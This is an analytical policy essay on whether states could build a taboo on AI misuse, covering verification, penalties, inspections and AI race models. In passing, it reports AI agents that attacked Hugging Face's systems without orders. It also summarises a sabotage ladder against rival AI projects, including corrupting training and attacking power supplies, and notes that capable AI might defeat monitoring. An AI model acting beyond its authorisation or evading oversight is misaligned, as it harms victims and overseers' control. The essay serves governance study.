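### Whether democracies are binding themselves first

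Amodei wants democracies to be the first to renounce certain uses of AI, but in 2026 the United States, the most powerful democracy, punished a company for insisting on a contract that ruled out spying on Americans and building fully autonomous weapons. The dispute does not prove that the Pentagon intends to do either, since it asked only for freedom to do anything lawful. But a government preparing to renounce these uses is unlikely to have fought so hard against excluding them from a contract.

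The Pentagon also has a serious argument. Voters elect presidents and legislators, not Amodei, to decide how the armed forces may fight. Most democracies would not want a private supplier to be able to make a military system refuse orders in wartime. Amodei has asked for legislation, which would answer this objection. If Congress banned the government from using AI for mass surveillance, elected representatives would have made the decision, and the ban would bind every supplier and every later administration until Congress repealed it. Without such a law, "lawful" is a weak limit, because existing law probably allows much of the surveillance he fears.

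American institutions have at least argued about the question in public. One federal judge ruled against the Pentagon, another dissented in Anthropic's favour, and the company still criticises the government while selling its products to other departments. A Chinese AI company would be unlikely to take the People's Liberation Army to court. But a taboo depends on the rule that emerges from the argument, and so far the Pentagon has kept its freedom of action.

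The nuclear taboo offers some encouragement. Dulles complained about it much as Michael complains about Anthropic's terms, and it restrained his government anyway. But that taboo was backed by public opinion, which Dulles could not overrule. No comparable popular movement supports Anthropic's exceptions, and the Pentagon can cancel the contract that contains them.

The administration's messages abroad have also been hard to reconcile. On 20 November Bessent presented human involvement in military decisions as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. Michael complained on the same channel that day about a supplier that restricts military uses of its AI, while American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. These positions are consistent if Washington accepts human control as a general principle but wants to decide for itself what it means. In that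 case, rivals have little reason to think Washington is giving anything up, and they can adopt the principle on the same terms.

### Whether the incidents of summer 2026 changed anything

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and two months later Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The attack probably made the channel easier to justify, but the accounts of the September agreement and of Bessent's speech do not connect the two. Governments also had other reasons to want a channel, including the spread of AI tools for hacking.

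The main governments' positions on limiting their own conduct changed little over the autumn. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons in November 2026, as the United States had in 2021. Both before and after the Washington summit, Trump refused to slow AI development. Xi called for human control of AI in July and repeated the call in Shenzhen.

The incidents had little effect, which is not very surprising. The July attack killed no one, and because nobody ordered it, it did not shame any government or give campaigners anyone to blame. People can also draw opposite conclusions from it. Someone who fears losing control of AI will see a reason to slow down, but Bessent argued in November that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An official who agrees with him may see each new incident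 as a reason to go faster.

Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and stopped nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Kennedy and Khrushchev had come close to a war that would have destroyed their countries, and each knew that the other had been frightened too. The AI incidents of 2026 have led to something like the hotline, but no agreement comparable to the test ban. Liao expects fatal AI mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

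Some American politicians want to move sooner. In late November Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, published an essay doubting that people could keep control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared it and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field). Her party won both houses on 3 November and takes control in January. Her colleagues may not agree with her, however, and Trump, who could veto such a law, still describes the technology as "almost completely good".

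## Detecting and punishing a breach

States enforce a taboo mainly by condemning governments that break it, so they need to know that a breach happened, who committed it and whether it was deliberate. Syria's gas attacks left victims, witnesses and chemical traces, but investigators still needed years to assign blame. Many misuses of AI would leave much less evidence. Neither the United States nor China has explained how it would check that the other keeps humans in charge of military decisions.

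Secrecy also harms governments that obey the rule, because rivals may assume that they are cheating, as Soviet officials did about American biological weapons.

### What an outsider could observe

A government that uses AI to sort its citizens by loyalty can do the work on its own computers, and the people it watches may never find out. Foreigners can see the cameras on the streets but not the analysis of the recordings, which they usually learn about from leaks. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency had been collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls for years. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that Chinese police used in Xinjiang and found that it flagged people for things like using too much electricity. In both cases it was clear who was responsible, but it was harder to prove a forbidden purpose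 because both governments said they were looking for terrorists.

Even an autonomous weapon's hardware may reveal little, because, as Lamberth and Scharre point out, a weapon with advanced software can look the same as one without it. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which it described as able to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish whether the drones had attacked on their own, and the manufacturer said an operator had to approve each strike. Wreckage can show that a drone carried the chip and software needed to attack on its own. To learn whether it was in autonomous mode, investigators would probably need its records or a witness from the unit that launched it.

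After an outbreak of disease, investigators would have to rule out a natural origin and a laboratory accident before they looked for a culprit. The FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect in the 2001 anthrax mailings to American politicians and journalists. He had died by then, and some scientists still doubted the FBI's conclusion. Evidence that AI had helped would be harder to find. If the attackers had used a company's online model, the company might have a record of their questions, but if they had run a downloaded model on their own machines, there might be no record outside their laboratory.

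The victim of a cyberattack on a power grid usually knows something is wrong but may not know who caused it. Almost five years passed before American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the 2015 blackout in Ukraine. The prosecutors also accused the same group of disguising its attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics as North Korea's work. AI could make such disguises easier to create, but it could also help investigators detect them.

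AI also makes it harder to show intent. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without orders, so a government whose agents break into a foreign hospital's network could claim, sometimes truthfully, that they also acted without orders. Always accepting this claim would give every offender an excuse, but never accepting it would punish governments for accidents and discourage them from reporting any. One solution is to hold governments responsible for failing to control their agents, regardless of intent. That rule is easier to enforce, but breaking it carries less stigma because people condemn carelessness less strongly than deliberate harm.

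Negotiators could also choose rules that are easier to check. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles because it was too hard to tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. States could also regulate behaviour that others can see, such as how closely an armed unmanned ship may approach another vessel. But a rule that is easier to check may require states to give up more, and neither Russia nor Ukraine is likely to give up all its small armed drones. Some uses of AI also have no visible feature that a rule could cover instead. Lamberth and Scharre note that an adversary probably could not observe what part AI plays in another country's nuclear command.

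### How large the penalty has to be

A government that weighs costs and benefits will obey a rule if

**chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach.**

Suppose a government would gain 10 units from a breach and has a 20% chance of being caught. A penalty of 50 gives an expected loss of 0.2 × 50 = 10, which only equals the gain. To deter the breach, the penalty must therefore exceed 50, or five times the gain.

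"Detection" here has to include every step needed before the offender is punished. Suppose other states have a 50% chance of noticing the breach, an 80% chance of identifying the offender once they notice, and a 50% chance of then agreeing to punish it. The chance of punishment is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20%. Better intelligence alone will not raise this figure much if governments are reluctant to act on what they learn.

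A taboo gives officials a reason to hold back even if nobody would find out. Dean Rusk's belief that using nuclear weapons would have marked his country for generations did not depend on an inspector. Suppose a breach would bring a gain of 10, and officials' own revulsion offsets 4 of it. An expected penalty of just over 6 is then enough to deter them. At a 20% chance of detection, the actual penalty must exceed 30, compared with 50 without the taboo.

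| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed, without a taboo | Penalty must exceed, with a felt cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 120 |
| 20% | 50 | 30 |
| 50% | 20 | 12 |
| 100% | 10 | 6 |

If officials' revulsion at a breach outweighs what the government would gain from it, the government will hold back without any outside penalty. Under a taboo in the strict sense, officials do not weigh the two at all. A taboo is therefore most valuable for acts that are hard to detect, such as domestic surveillance. But taboos are also hard to build around acts that people rarely see. A rival cannot measure how much revulsion a government's officials feel, so it may insist on inspections even if the taboo is real.

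Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, developed a more realistic version of the condition. Their model has two states, one of which might secretly build a weapon while the other watches. The penalty for cheating is the loss of whatever the agreement was worth to the cheater. The state will comply if

**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG.**

λ is the chance that an attempt to build the weapon succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects the attempt if it has not yet succeeded. S is the most that the agreement can offer for compliance, k is the cost of the attempt, and G is how much better it is to have the weapon than to be caught and punished. The factor δ makes future gains and losses count for a little less than present ones.

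For example, if λ is 10%, τ is 20%, k is 1 and G is 80, and we treat δ as 1, the right-hand side is 7 and the agreement must be worth at least 25 to the state that might cheat. That minimum would rise to 70 if there were no chance of early detection and fall to 7 if early detection were certain.

In the model, everyone finds out once the weapon is ready, but a secret system for sorting citizens by loyalty could work for years without anyone abroad noticing. If the other side had only a 20% chance of discovering the cheating, whether or not the cheating had succeeded, the agreement in this example would have to be worth 35. Coe and Vaynman also assume that the watching state never mistakes compliance for cheating. AI agents that break into foreign networks on their own would cause this mistake.

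### Inspections that reassure and expose

Rival governments could detect breaches more reliably by letting in each other's inspectors. They rarely do, even though arms races waste a lot of money. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also learn things their side could use in an attack, such as where a base is vulnerable and how well its troops are equipped.

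An agreement has to allow enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better by exploiting what it learns. Suppose deterrence requires a 60% chance of detecting cheating, but any inspections that give more than a 40% chance would expose the inspected country to attack. Then no agreement can satisfy both sides, even though both would prefer one to an arms race. In the model, if inspections revealed only cheating, the two sides could always agree, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect inspection would reveal any cheating at once, so the inspecting side would be no worse off than without an agreement.

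Iraq is the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein, they argue, feared the United States would use the inspectors' information to help overthrow him. Washington took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. American suspicion had some basis, because Saddam did intend to restart the programmes after sanctions ended.

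Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it did not trust Germany. The great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count without permission. Most of the superpowers' later agreements covered weapons that each could monitor from outside. When they accepted inspectors, they sometimes restricted what the inspectors could see. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors at former missile factories could weigh or X-ray large vehicles at the gate but could not enter the factories.

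AI makes this trade-off severe. An inspector would have to look at whom an intelligence agency was watching, and why, to confirm that it was not sorting citizens by loyalty. A foreign engineer checking a drone's software might have to read code that would help an enemy to jam the drone. The owner could also change the software after the engineer had left, which takes much less time than building another missile. Lamberth and Scharre consider devices that would report any change, but warn that a routine update just before a war could set off an alarm and make the crisis worse. States could instead build the permitted software into hardware that is difficult to alter, but then they could not improve it quickly.

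Other proposals would let inspectors check whether a site is complying without seeing its secrets. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes, as a speculative idea, an AI inspector that would examine a site's code and report only whether the site was obeying the rules. Each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the inspector, and neither is likely to accept a system that the other built alone.

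Politics can also change how much outside scrutiny a government will tolerate. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and unrest sometimes make agreements possible, because rivals who had expected deception become uncertain and take a calculated risk on intensive verification (checks that the other side is keeping its word). The Soviet Union's acceptance of short-notice chemical weapons inspections under Gorbachev seems to fit this argument.

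### Whether anyone can monitor AI development

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, lists "verification impossibility" among the reasons AI is harder to control than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also lists AI's dual-use nature, which *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) treats as a dilemma for arms control in general.

Secret development of the largest AI systems may be possible to detect, because training them takes thousands of specialised chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips, since a secret data centre may be difficult to find once it is full of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes several layers of checks, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. These include security cameras, information from companies that supply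 data centres, and inspections of building designs for hidden rooms. Whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could help even if a developer spread its training over many small sites.

The most detailed plan is a draft treaty that researchers at MIRI published in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that stops the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. Countries could keep using existing systems. The treaty would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations in total, which is less than developers had used for some leading models by mid-2025, and would require approval for those above 10²².

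Inspectors would check several things:

- **Chips.** Every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip widely used for AI) would have to be in a declared building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would have 120 days to register its chips, with serial numbers where possible, and would have to announce transfers 14 days in advance.
- **Training runs.** For runs that need approval, developers would hand over their training code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing.
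- **Activity in data centres.** Inspectors would use cameras and measure electricity, heat and network traffic. They could also repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether they got the same result.
- **Research.** Officials would interview AI researchers and protect whistleblowers, because better methods could produce dangerous systems with fewer chips.

The limits are meant to make a small hidden group of chips of little use for forbidden training. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit but about two years to reach the upper one. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could find data centres with 10,000 H100s or more. They are unsure about centres with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and one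 Dutch company, ASML, makes a machine needed to produce them.

These limits would weaken as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a single chip could do work that once took more than 16. The draft therefore restricts research as well, which would be much harder to enforce and would alarm many scientists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that highly capable AI might help a government defeat the monitoring.

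The plan also depends on the United States and China, the two countries it most needs to restrain. Its governing council would approve inspections of suspected cheats, and would act only when both countries agreed. Each could therefore refuse to approve an inspection of its own sites, although the draft also encourages both to gather their own intelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to sign such an agreement.

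### Why monitoring development does not reveal misuse

Even if the treaty stopped every country from training forbidden models, a government could still use an existing model in a declared data centre to read its citizens' messages. The inspectors would see chips running an approved system, as the treaty allows. Scher and colleagues say that checking whether someone is creating a new AI is much easier than checking that nobody is using an existing one dangerously.

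Training an AI model looks different from using one, even from outside. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange much more data with one another than use does, so inspectors could prevent it by fitting slower network cables. But translating a medical textbook and sorting intercepted conversations by the speakers' loyalty put similar demands on the machines, so inspectors would have to read the requests and answers to tell them apart. AI companies already do something like this to catch customers who ask for help with biological weapons, but a government is unlikely to let foreigners read its intelligence agency's requests.

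A government would be most likely to misuse AI at military and intelligence sites, and the draft treaty gives foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites. That concession is sensible in an agreement on AI training, since neither country would sign without it, but it leaves a large gap in detection for a taboo on misuse.

Monitoring could still help in some cases. A register of chips would show roughly how much computing power a government had, and a sudden expansion at an interior ministry might prompt questions. Whistleblower channels that governments had set up for forbidden research could also receive reports of forbidden uses. But a small drone carries its own chip and would be far below the treaty's limits, and a few chips might be enough to plan a single biological attack.

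Monitoring AI development may also become harder to separate from monitoring its use. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not find it obvious that existing models could do much to help create superintelligence. By September 2026, Amodei had written that AI was speeding up its own development. If he is right, a treaty on development would also have to cover what researchers do with the models they already have, and its inspectors would face the same problem as those monitoring use.

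### Shame, sanctions and courts

Even good evidence has no effect unless somebody acts on it. Public shaming is the penalty that takes the fewest resources and is most closely tied to a taboo. It works only if people are convinced, and a government that learned of a breach from a spy or an intercepted message may not want to reveal how it knows. Publishing the evidence could also help the offender hide the next breach, and could encourage other states to cheat if it showed that cheating was common.

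Governments may also keep quiet about a breach to protect an agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, complains that the United States is typically reluctant to publicize violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. This is somewhat exaggerated, since the United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and withdrew in 2019. But the withdrawal freed Russia from the treaty's limits, which shows why a government might hesitate.

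Sanctions hurt the offender more, but they also hurt the countries that impose them. In 2021 the United States, the European Union, Britain and Canada sanctioned a few Chinese officials over the treatment of the Uyghurs. China denied the abuses and retaliated against European politicians and scholars. Broader sanctions would have hurt China more, but they would also have hurt Western companies that depended on Chinese trade.

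Suppliers can also withdraw technology. In 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to 28 Chinese police bodies and companies over the repression in Xinjiang. Hikvision, a large maker of surveillance cameras, was on the list but continued to sell cameras. Advanced AI chips would be harder to replace than camera parts. But the US already withholds many of the best chips from China to stay ahead, so it cannot threaten to cut off those chips as punishment. To deter misuse this way, it would have to sell them to governments that behaved well.

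Criminal courts could punish the officials responsible, as Amodei proposes, without punishing a whole population. The International Criminal Court can try crimes against humanity, but the United States, China and Russia have not joined it. The UN Security Council can refer a case involving a non-member, but any of the three can veto a referral. The court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children. He stayed away from a summit in South Africa that year, but Mongolia, a member of the court, received him in 2024 without arresting him. A warrant can inconvenience a powerful leader, and might worry junior officials who hope to travel or expect their government to fall.

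### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a harsher response. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang of Meta. They argue that any major power will sabotage a rival's project before it produces an AI that could dominate that power or might escape everyone's control. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

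Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses that begins with spying. A state could then bribe or blackmail insiders, or secretly corrupt the training so that the finished model performs badly. If that failed, it could launch overt cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or a nearby power station. Missile strikes on the data centre would come later, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think burying a large project to protect it would be very expensive and would make construction take three to five times as long.

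Sabotage deters a breach by both penalizing the offender and reducing its gain, because the offender loses the system before it can benefit from it. It also needs no court or vote. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a treaty to halt AI development as "toothless" without verification, and think the threat of sabotage could persuade rivals to accept inspections. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short public version of the argument, urges the United States to make clear that it would retaliate against any project of this kind.

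The threat works only if each side can see what the other is doing and can still disrupt it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that a project's security would then have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in a rival state. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to resist hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A government under attack might also mistake an attempt to disable one data centre for the start of a wider war.

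Sabotage is also poorly suited to enforcing a taboo on misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues want to use it to stop a rival from gaining overwhelming power, so the threat would apply even to a government that had harmed nobody. Sabotage would be an excessive response to domestic surveillance, which needs no superintelligence and runs on computers that may also serve hospitals and banks. If the attackers used AI, as they probably would, an attack on a power station would itself break the proposed taboo against using AI to disable civilian infrastructure. States could make an exception for attacks on data centres, but each would then decide for itself which projects deserved an attack.

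### Who would punish a great power

The United States and China have most of the advanced AI, and other countries would find them the hardest to punish. Smaller states can condemn them, but few can afford to cut off trade with either. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle withhold essential chips and chipmaking machines from the United States, but both rely on it for their security.

A great power can also leave an agreement when inspections become inconvenient. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts how Russia suspended its part in the inspections and information exchanges under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. Western countries had already imposed heavy sanctions over the war, so they had fewer penalties left to threaten.

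When a great power breaks a taboo, another great power is most likely to punish it, by responding in kind. Fear of retaliation could discourage a state from attacking a rival's water supply, because the rival could attack its water supply in return. That fear does not protect citizens from spying by their own government. Retaliation can also destroy a rule, as it did with the rule against bombing cities.

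Punishment can also come from within a country. After Snowden's disclosures, a US federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorise the mass collection of Americans' phone records, and Congress ended the programme in its existing form that year. No foreign government could have forced the United States to do this. The change depended on a free press, independent judges and a legislature that worried about voters, none of which constrains the Chinese leadership in the same way. It also depended on an insider willing to break the law. Snowden still faces criminal charges in the United States and lives in Russia.

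## Whether a taboo on misuse slows the race to build

A taboo on misuse would leave governments free to build more capable AI, just as the nuclear taboo left the superpowers free to enlarge their arsenals. It could slow the race only by making governments less afraid of losing. How much it slows the race depends on how far ahead the leader is, what else the winner gains, and whether the loser believes the winner's promise not to misuse its AI.

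### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple mathematical model of such a race. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values the outcomes as follows:

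- Its own safe AI is worth 1.
- A rival's safe AI is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- A disaster is worth 0, whoever causes it.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can accept defeat or try to overtake. If it accepts defeat, the leader's AI is safe with probability s, so the follower can expect s(1 − e). To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and it can then expect a payoff of almost s − Δ. The follower therefore accepts defeat if

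**s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ,**

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses

**s = Δ/e,**

or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

If governments believed in a taboo on misuse, enmity (e) would fall, because a rival's victory would threaten them less. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the taboo halves enmity to 0.5, safety doubles to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The follower could still overtake by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because its expected payoff from letting the leader win is already 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured the enmity between Washington and Beijing.

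Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the follower's enmity. The leader takes risks because it knows how badly the follower wants to avoid losing. So if the United States is ahead, its caution depends on what China fears from an American victory, but Amodei's proposed taboo mostly addresses American fears about China winning.

Knowing more about a rival can also be dangerous. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

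| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Lower enmity helps in every row, but the teams are safest when they know nothing. A team that discovers a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. Inspectors who revealed each side's progress could therefore make a race more dangerous, unless they also confirmed that both sides were taking precautions. The model doesn't include such confirmation or any agreement between the teams. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach.

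More competitors usually raise the chance of disaster. With an enmity of 1 and all capabilities known, it rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

### What later models change

In the original model, a team chooses its level of safety once, and a disaster ruins everyone. Later models have many rounds and spread the harm differently. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety move faster in each round but risk a setback that falls on them alone. This describes a company with a faulty product better than an AI that escapes human control. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers discover the carelessness and refuse to buy, but a ministry building a secret military system has no such customers.

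*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives numbers that help to separate fear from greed. Two developers who are always careful earn an average of 59 points each. One who always cuts corners against a careful rival earns 121.6 if it avoids a setback, while the careful rival gets only 5.4. If both cut corners, each earns 68 unless it suffers a setback. The result depends on how likely a setback is:

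- Below 51.5%, cutting corners pays whatever the other does. As long as the risk is also above about 13%, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would earn more by being careful.
- Between 51.5% and 92.1%, each does best by copying the other. Two careful developers will stay careful and two careless ones will stay careless, as in a stag hunt.
- Above 92.1%, being careful pays whatever the other does.

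A taboo would make losing more tolerable. If it raised the careful loser's payoff from 5.4 to 30, two careless developers would be stuck in their carelessness only at risks below about 56%, instead of 92%. The 51.5% threshold would not change, because it depends on how much a developer gains by beating a careful rival. A taboo can therefore calm a race driven by fear of losing, but it does little to curb the ambition to win.

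*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms with no hostility between them. Each chooses its speed at every moment, while safety research and institutions improve at a steady rate. The firms are more likely to hold back if safety work advances quickly, if the danger is greater and if they care more about the future. But in one version of the model, both may still race even when safety work advances almost as fast as AI can, because each expects the other to race. Rivals can therefore need an agreement even when they are not hostile.

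### The winner's promise

A taboo reassures the loser of the race only if the loser expects the winner to keep it. Once the race is won, the winner might be strong enough to ignore any punishment, and the loser would have given up its best chance to prevent this. Scholars of international relations call this a commitment problem. Both sides might prefer a race in which the winner shows restraint, but neither can guarantee that it will show restraint if it wins.

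The model can include this doubt. Suppose half of the follower's enmity comes from fear that the winner will abuse its power, and half from lost wealth and ordinary military advantage. Even if the follower fully believes the taboo will hold, e falls only from 1 to 0.5. If the follower thinks the winner has an even chance of keeping its word, e falls only to 0.75. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety then rises from 0.2 to about 0.27, compared with 0.4 under full belief.

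The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, which is somewhat encouraging. But it had few bombs at first and needed allies, airmen and voters. A government with powerful AI might need far fewer people. If AI let leaders do without the people who might refuse an order, it would weaken the restraints that Tannenwald believes helped create the nuclear taboo.

The winner might also break the taboo gradually. Amodei suggests that a country might be able to take over others with surveillance and propaganda alone, and that there might never be a clear moment when a nuclear response seemed appropriate. The loser might then wait for an obvious violation until it was too late to respond.

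Governments could make the promise more believable by limiting their own power before they win the race. Amodei suggests having branches of government other than the executive oversee military AI. A rival would have more reason to trust a country whose courts and legislature could stop an attack, though a determined president might get around them. China has no comparable independent institutions, so Americans would find its promise harder to believe. Chinese officials could also doubt an American promise, because it may last only until the next election.

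A promise not to misuse AI is also easier to believe if winning the race does not bring total power. If the leader's advantage is modest or temporary, the loser can still retaliate, and the winner has to think about its reputation. A taboo on misuse is therefore easiest to believe in when victory would be least decisive, but governments also need it least in that situation.

### What would remain worth racing for

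Even if every government trusted the winner of the race not to misuse AI, they would all still want the money AI could bring in. Amodei imagines AI companies and their suppliers earning around $3 trillion a year, and calls AI a "glittering prize" that makes restraint very difficult. A country that came second might have to buy medicines, software and weapons from the winner. It would also have less influence over other countries, even if the winner never used AI to spy on or attack anyone.

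A taboo would also leave states able to seek ordinary military advantage from AI. It might forbid drones that choose their own human targets, but governments could still use AI to design better aircraft, repair submarines faster or plan the movement of supplies. These uses are unlikely to arouse revulsion, and together they might decide a war.

Sharing the gains could reduce this part of enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds to the original race model a promise by AI developers to give away part of any enormous profits. Governments could in principle make a similar promise to each other. Such a promise would have the same commitment problem as the taboo, because the winner would have to hand over the money when it no longer needed the loser's cooperation.

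A taboo between states also does little to slow the race between companies, which would continue even if Washington and Beijing trusted each other completely. OpenAI would worry about losing customers to Anthropic even if it had no fear that Anthropic would use AI to seize power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a few largely unregulated companies racing for market share and investors' money as a recipe for "the worst possible outcomes".

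The danger of losing control would also remain. In the model, a leader can make its system completely safe by going slowly enough, so anything that reduces the pressure to hurry helps. In reality, developers may not know how to make a very capable system safe at any speed. A taboo on misuse might give them more time, but they would still have to work out how to make the system safe, and the taboo would not forbid them to build it.

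Rivalry can also make officials accept risks they would normally reject. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind seemed worse. Racing would also draw time and money away from safety research and encourage secrecy, which makes public debate harder. If several developers can build a dangerous system, the least cautious one may decide what happens to everyone. A taboo would therefore not help much if it reassured most governments but not one that was close to building such a system.

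### The danger of trusting too much

A government that trusts a taboo may suffer the most when the taboo fails. Suppose the United States leads by 0.2 and believes that a taboo has reduced China's enmity to 0.5. It chooses a safety level of 0.4. If China's enmity is really 1, China will overtake the United States by cutting its own safety to just below 0.2, and will have the AI if it works. The chance of disaster is then slightly more than 80%, about the same as without the taboo.

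The secret Soviet biological weapons programme shows that this worry is realistic. The United States had given up its own biological weapons but still had nuclear ones, so the deception did not leave it defenceless. A country that had slowed its AI development might have nothing comparable to fall back on.

Governments can reduce the risk by continuing to watch their rivals and keeping defences against the forbidden acts. But a defensive programme may look like preparation for an attack, particularly when the same AI system finds weaknesses in computer networks for both defence and attack. A government that takes too many precautions may therefore convince its rival that it does not believe in the taboo.

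### How a taboo could help anyway

Taboos could still ease the race if governments chose taboos that addressed their rivals' fears. Chinese leaders probably fear that the United States would use a lead in AI to disable their nuclear forces or bring down their government. A credible American promise not to do either would reassure them more than a rule against domestic surveillance would. The promise would also require more from the United States, and it conflicts with Amodei's wish to help democratic intelligence services weaken autocracies from within.

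A taboo may also help rivals agree on terms. Governments cannot easily report or complain about an incident if they disagree about what "human control" means. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid progress and to prepare ways to check compliance. Negotiating a narrow rule on misuse could give officials practice for that harder task. But they could also spend years arguing over definitions while development continues, as diplomats in Geneva have done with autonomous weapons.

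Refusal by scientists and companies is a third route. AI companies compete for a small number of skilled researchers, who could slow a project by leaving it. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare to slow the automation of AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress.

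These employees objected mainly to how fast their companies were building AI rather than to what governments might do with it. A taboo on misuse could still make it easier for an engineer to turn down a surveillance project by giving them a widely accepted reason. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that rival companies become much more interested in a responsible practice after a few job candidates choose Anthropic because of it. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but norms could plausibly spread between companies this way.

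So far, one resignation and a petition have not visibly slowed any company. Refusal could slow the United States more than China, because Chinese researchers would take greater risks by speaking out. An American official might reasonably see a staff revolt as helping Beijing.

Finally, a taboo on use may help lead to a treaty on development, as the ban on using poison gas helped lead to the ban on possessing it sixty-eight years later. In January, Amodei thought that powerful AI might be one or two years away. The precedent is encouraging only if governments can act much faster than they did on gas, or if AI takes much longer to develop than he expects.

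### Staying ahead by withholding chips

Amodei never meant the taboo alone to restrain the race. In January he called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He wanted democracies to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them. He expected this to delay autocracies by a few years, giving democracies time to build AI more carefully and still win comfortably. A common legal framework would govern the race between companies in democracies.

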